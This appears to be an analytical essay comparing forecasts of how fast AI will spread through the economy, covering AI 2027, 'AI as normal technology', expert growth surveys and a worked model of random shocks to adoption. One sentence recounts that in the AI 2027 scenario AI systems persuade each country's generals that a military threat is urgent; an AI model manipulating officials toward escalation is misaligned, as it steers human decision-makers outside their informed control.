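The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, so slow hospitals and courts matter less than Narayanan and Kapoor think. A hospital that bought one of the older prediction tools needed meetings, a contract, IT specialists and training, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. Because a chatbot is general and in some ways resembles a human assistant, people can fit it into their work without waiting for their employer.

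Both sides cite surveys of doctors. The AI Futures Project points to one in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys asked different questions, and neither figure measures how many decisions AI changed.

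The AI Futures Project also objects to judging AI by hours of use, noting that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Light use can have large effects once someone has made the complementary investment, and Amazon spent many years building the warehouses and delivery networks that make those minutes useful.

Rapid adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces is enough for the group's argument. The evidence so far is mixed. AI companies have adopted their own models very quickly, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. But the Pentagon's new command for autonomous weapons will not open before late 2027, so armed forces, at least, still take years to reorganise.

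The group also expects superintelligent AI to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. But opponents of a change would have AI as well. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in law, competition between the two sides can absorb the gains from AI. For example, a case does not end any sooner if both sides' lawyers write ten times as many briefs.

Self-driving cars show where the two camps differ. Narayanan and Kapoor say the cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how fast testing on real roads could expand. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently would need far less testing. Less testing would bring the capability sooner but would not guarantee adoption. Kapoor and colleagues note that self-driving cars still face resistance despite being safer than human drivers.

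The group's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In the version where companies keep racing, AI takes over research at a leading American company during 2027, and the public gets access to a superintelligent system in 2028. Economic growth rises sharply, and the United States and China, each fearing the other's weapons, then set up special economic zones where governments waive bureaucratic rules and AI directs the building of factories. The scenario compares this to the conversion of industry in the Second World War. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month, more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible for 2030 after a surge in demand.

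So even in this very fast scenario, physical industry expands under something like wartime mobilisation. The shock isn't strictly external, because AI systems persuade each country's generals that the threat is urgent. New medicines get no such exemption and still move through the American drug regulator at a speed the scenario calls "excruciatingly slow". The two camps largely agree on this regulatory bottleneck.

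### A path that starts inside a few companies

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets it rapidly improve itself. Extremely capable systems then arrive in a society much like today's, so AI need not be widely adopted first. If we are on this path, low use of AI among ordinary firms is not evidence that transformative impact is far away.

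Forethought contrasts this with a "turbocharged economy", in which AI changes many industries before the explosion begins. It doubts that people should plan mainly for the silent path, because today's systems already seem close to being able to drive important changes and technologies rarely improve in one large jump, so some transformation would probably come first. It accepts that diffusion can cause real delays but thinks adoption can be sudden once a technology is good enough.

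Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automating the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Automating AI research helps mainly with the first kind, so a company could have a superhuman system in its data centre while hospitals and farms worked as before. The system would still have to spread to change the economy, unless adoption by a few powerful users, such as governments or armies, was enough.

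Whether research can speed up in isolation is also uncertain. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* presents this as a central difference between *AI 2027*, in which progress happens largely inside a laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who think progress depends on feedback from real use. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in a test of open-ended research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose success is easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. However, Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

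The silent path may also need customers, because training and running frontier models costs enormous sums. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, firms take years to build AI into complex processes, the promised economic gains fail to appear, and geopolitical tension makes investors nervous. Private funding for huge new training facilities then dries up. Slow diffusion can therefore delay progress in the laboratory, especially if a financial shock arrives before revenue has grown enough to replace investors' money.

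Forecasts of this path usually date an event inside a company. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, concerns an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's timelines got slightly shorter. Reaching that milestone would be important, but knowing when it will happen is not enough to date a change in GDP.

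### Surveys that separate capability from economic effect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide the best survey evidence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked people which of three scenarios a panel of experts would judge closest to AI's capabilities at the end of 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
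- In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days.
- In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

Respondents were told that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, which regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

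Respondents then forecast average annual growth in American GDP for two periods, the five years up to 2030 and the five years up to 2050. For each period, they gave an overall forecast and another that assumed the rapid scenario had come true. The table shows the median answers.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
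| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Growth was about 2.4% a year in 2021–25. The median economist therefore expects AI that surpasses people at most tasks to add about one percentage point to growth. This would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast, a large gain but well short of an industrial revolution. The economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario, and their median range for growth in 2050 is 1% to 7%.

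Economists explaining why powerful AI might bring only modest growth most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. But in the rapid scenario AI has those capabilities by 2030, so by 2045–49 it has had at least 15 years to spread. A growth forecast of 3.5% for that period means either that diffusion will still be far from complete or that AI will do little for growth even after it has spread. We can't tell which from the growth forecasts alone, and only in the first case is there much adoption left for a shock to speed up.

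Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run effects comes mainly from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it will arrive. Based on the median answers, even an economist who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise their 2030 growth forecast by less than one percentage point.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average, and they might care unusually strongly about the subject. The survey also closed in February 2026, before the strongest current models came out.

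A second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), has separate questions on capability and impact. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so when. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047.

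The panel rated impact on a scale that ranks technologies by their broad effect on society. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking with electricity by 2040, a 24% chance of ranking with agriculture, and an 11% chance of ranking with the rise of humans. The last two add up to 35%, while the panel's answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because one set of figures is averages and the other medians. Still, it seems that many panellists expect enormous social effects without AI that beats professionals in every office job. The date of transformative impact therefore need not equal the date of AGI plus an adoption lag.

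### A model with a random shock

Some of these forecasts include shocks, but the effect of those shocks is hard to isolate. *AI 2027* and the Centre for Future Generations' scenario present them as events in a story, with no probability per year. Karger and colleagues asked for overall forecasts that reflect AI together with "other trends and shocks", so the answers include respondents' views of wars and recessions. However, the study varied only AI capabilities and government policies. Estimating a shock's effect on adoption therefore requires a separate calculation, and a simple one shows which assumptions matter.

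Suppose ten years of diffusion remain at the normal pace, and a shock has a constant 10% yearly rate of arrival. Only the first shock counts. The chance that none has arrived after t years is e^(-0.1t), which is 37% after ten years. The average time until the shock arrives or diffusion finishes, whichever comes first, is

(1 − e^(-1)) / 0.1 = 6.3 years

On average, then, 3.7 years' worth of diffusion remains when the normal pace ends. If the shock permanently triples the pace, the remainder takes a third as long, and the mean is 6.3 + 3.7/3, or about 7.5 years. If the shock permanently halves the pace, the remainder takes twice as long, and the mean is 6.3 + 2 × 3.7, or about 13.7 years.

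Adoption finishes within five years only if the tripling in speed arrives within the first 2.5 years, because a shock after s years gives a finishing time of s + (10 − s)/3. The chance of a shock that early is 1 − e^(-0.25), or 22%.

Few shocks change the pace permanently, so in the lower half of the table, the pace instead returns to normal after two years.

| Effect of the first shock | Mean time to finish | Chance of finishing within 5 years | Chance of taking over 15 years |
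|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 10.0 years | 0% | 0% |
| Triples the pace for good | 7.5 | 22% | 0% |
| Halves the pace for good | 13.7 | 0% | 39% |
| Either for good, equally likely | 10.6 | 11% | 20% |
| Triples the pace for two years | 8.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Halves the pace for two years | 10.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Either for two years, equally likely | 9.3 | 0% | 0% |

When good and bad permanent shocks are equally likely, the mean time stays close to ten years, but the range becomes much wider. There is a one-in-ten chance of finishing in under 4.8 years and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 17.8. A forecast that gives only the mean would therefore leave out nearly all of the shocks' effect.

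The mean also rises slightly, because halving the pace doubles the remaining time, whereas tripling it cuts that time by only two-thirds. The mean would stay at ten years only if 60% of permanent shocks were helpful. An even mix of two-year shocks lowers the mean instead, because two years at triple pace gain four years of progress, while two years at half pace lose only one. So whether an even mix of shocks brings the date forward or pushes it back depends on how long their effects last.

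Making the speed-up temporary raises the mean only from 7.5 to 8.0 years. But it removes any chance of finishing within five years, because even an immediate shock saves only four years. Someone who thinks a crisis could bring a transformed economy by 2031 is therefore assuming that the speed-up would last.

### Choosing the inputs

A forecast must first specify which impact it is dating. If the share of American firms using AI keeps following its recent logistic curve, it will rise from 25% to 90% in about 6.6 years, by the middle of 2033. Deep reorganisation will take longer and has no comparably clear trend. On Forethought's silent path, the relevant quantity is instead the time needed to automate research, which should replace the diffusion time in the model.

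Bottlenecks limit how much time a shock can save. If half of the ten years is work that a shock can't speed up, such as long medical trials, a shock tomorrow that tripled the pace of everything else would still leave 5 + 5/3, or about 6.7, years. The relevant shock might be a change in payment rules for a hospital, or a loss of funding or chips for an AI laboratory.

The arrival rate should count only shocks that hit that bottleneck. Recessions are common enough to justify a rate of 10% a year, since Graetz and Michaels counted 71 in 17 countries over 42 years, or about one per country every ten years. But many recessions don't help a firm held back by regulation. If the right kind of shock comes only once in 50 years on average and permanently triples the speed of adoption, the mean adoption time is 9.4 years and the chance of finishing within five years falls to 5%. The rate may also change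 over time, because AI accidents become more likely as use grows.

There is little evidence on how large the effect is or how long it lasts. A permanent tripling is a high estimate, particularly for technology that requires firms to reorganise. The pandemic transformed remote work, but in German offices the investments made during it added only about a third as much frontier technology as the earlier pace would have. For deep uses of AI, the two-year cases in the table are probably more realistic than the permanent ones.

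Forecasters can also easily count shocks twice. Suppose the ten years comes from the history of earlier technologies, and those technologies spread while shocks arrived at the 10% rate and permanently tripled the pace. The ten years then already includes the effect of shocks, without which adoption would have taken about 14.6 years. If such shocks are as common in the future, the right forecast is still ten years, and a forecaster who applies the model to that figure will mistakenly get 7.5. The long-run lags that Comin and Mestieri estimated carry this risk because they cover two world wars and the Great Depression.

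The same caution applies to Karger and colleagues' overall growth forecasts, which should already allow for shocks. It applies much less to the trend in American AI use since 2023. No large shock disturbed that trend, so adding shocks to it is reasonable.

Finally, the normal pace of diffusion might not stay constant. If better models made diffusion 10% faster each year, ten years of work would take about 7.0 years with no shock at all. That would save more time than a 10% yearly chance of the pace permanently tripling. So far there is little sign of this acceleration in the share of firms using AI. But AI agents that do some of the integration work are recent, and a modest yearly improvement would be hard to see in three years of data.

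A small example from ChatGPT shows how a developer might remove a barrier to adoption without a crisis. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried them on any given day. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. Users did not have to learn anything. However, barriers inside the product are the easiest for AI companies to remove, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about barriers outside it.

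### Observations that would favour each position

| Position | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion takes decades | Models improve greatly by 2030, but most workers still use AI for only a few tasks | Old, regulated firms reorganise within two or three years of starting |
| AI removes the barriers | Firms that start in 2028 reach deep use much sooner than those that started in 2024 | Later starters take just as long, despite better models |
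| AI research is automated first | Reviewers accept AI's open-ended research, and progress speeds up while outside use stays shallow | Progress slows when revenue or feedback from customers falls short |
| Adoption waits for a shock | Hours of use jump after a recession or labour shortage, more in harder-hit places, and stay high | Use deepens just as fast in places that the shock missed |

Comparing firms by when they started is the most practical of these tests, because researchers could begin now without waiting for a crisis. They would have to compare firms of similar size in the same industry, since the firms that wait longest often have the work that is hardest to change.

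*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a joint statement by members of both camps, predicts that AI will reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028. It also predicts that, until at least 2029, AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks and remain unsuitable for settings that demand very high reliability. These predictions apply to the period before any strong AGI. Record test scores alongside embarrassing mistakes would therefore be little evidence for either camp. An AI that hospitals or airlines could safely leave to run critical systems in 2028 would surprise both camps, unless strong AGI had arrived first.
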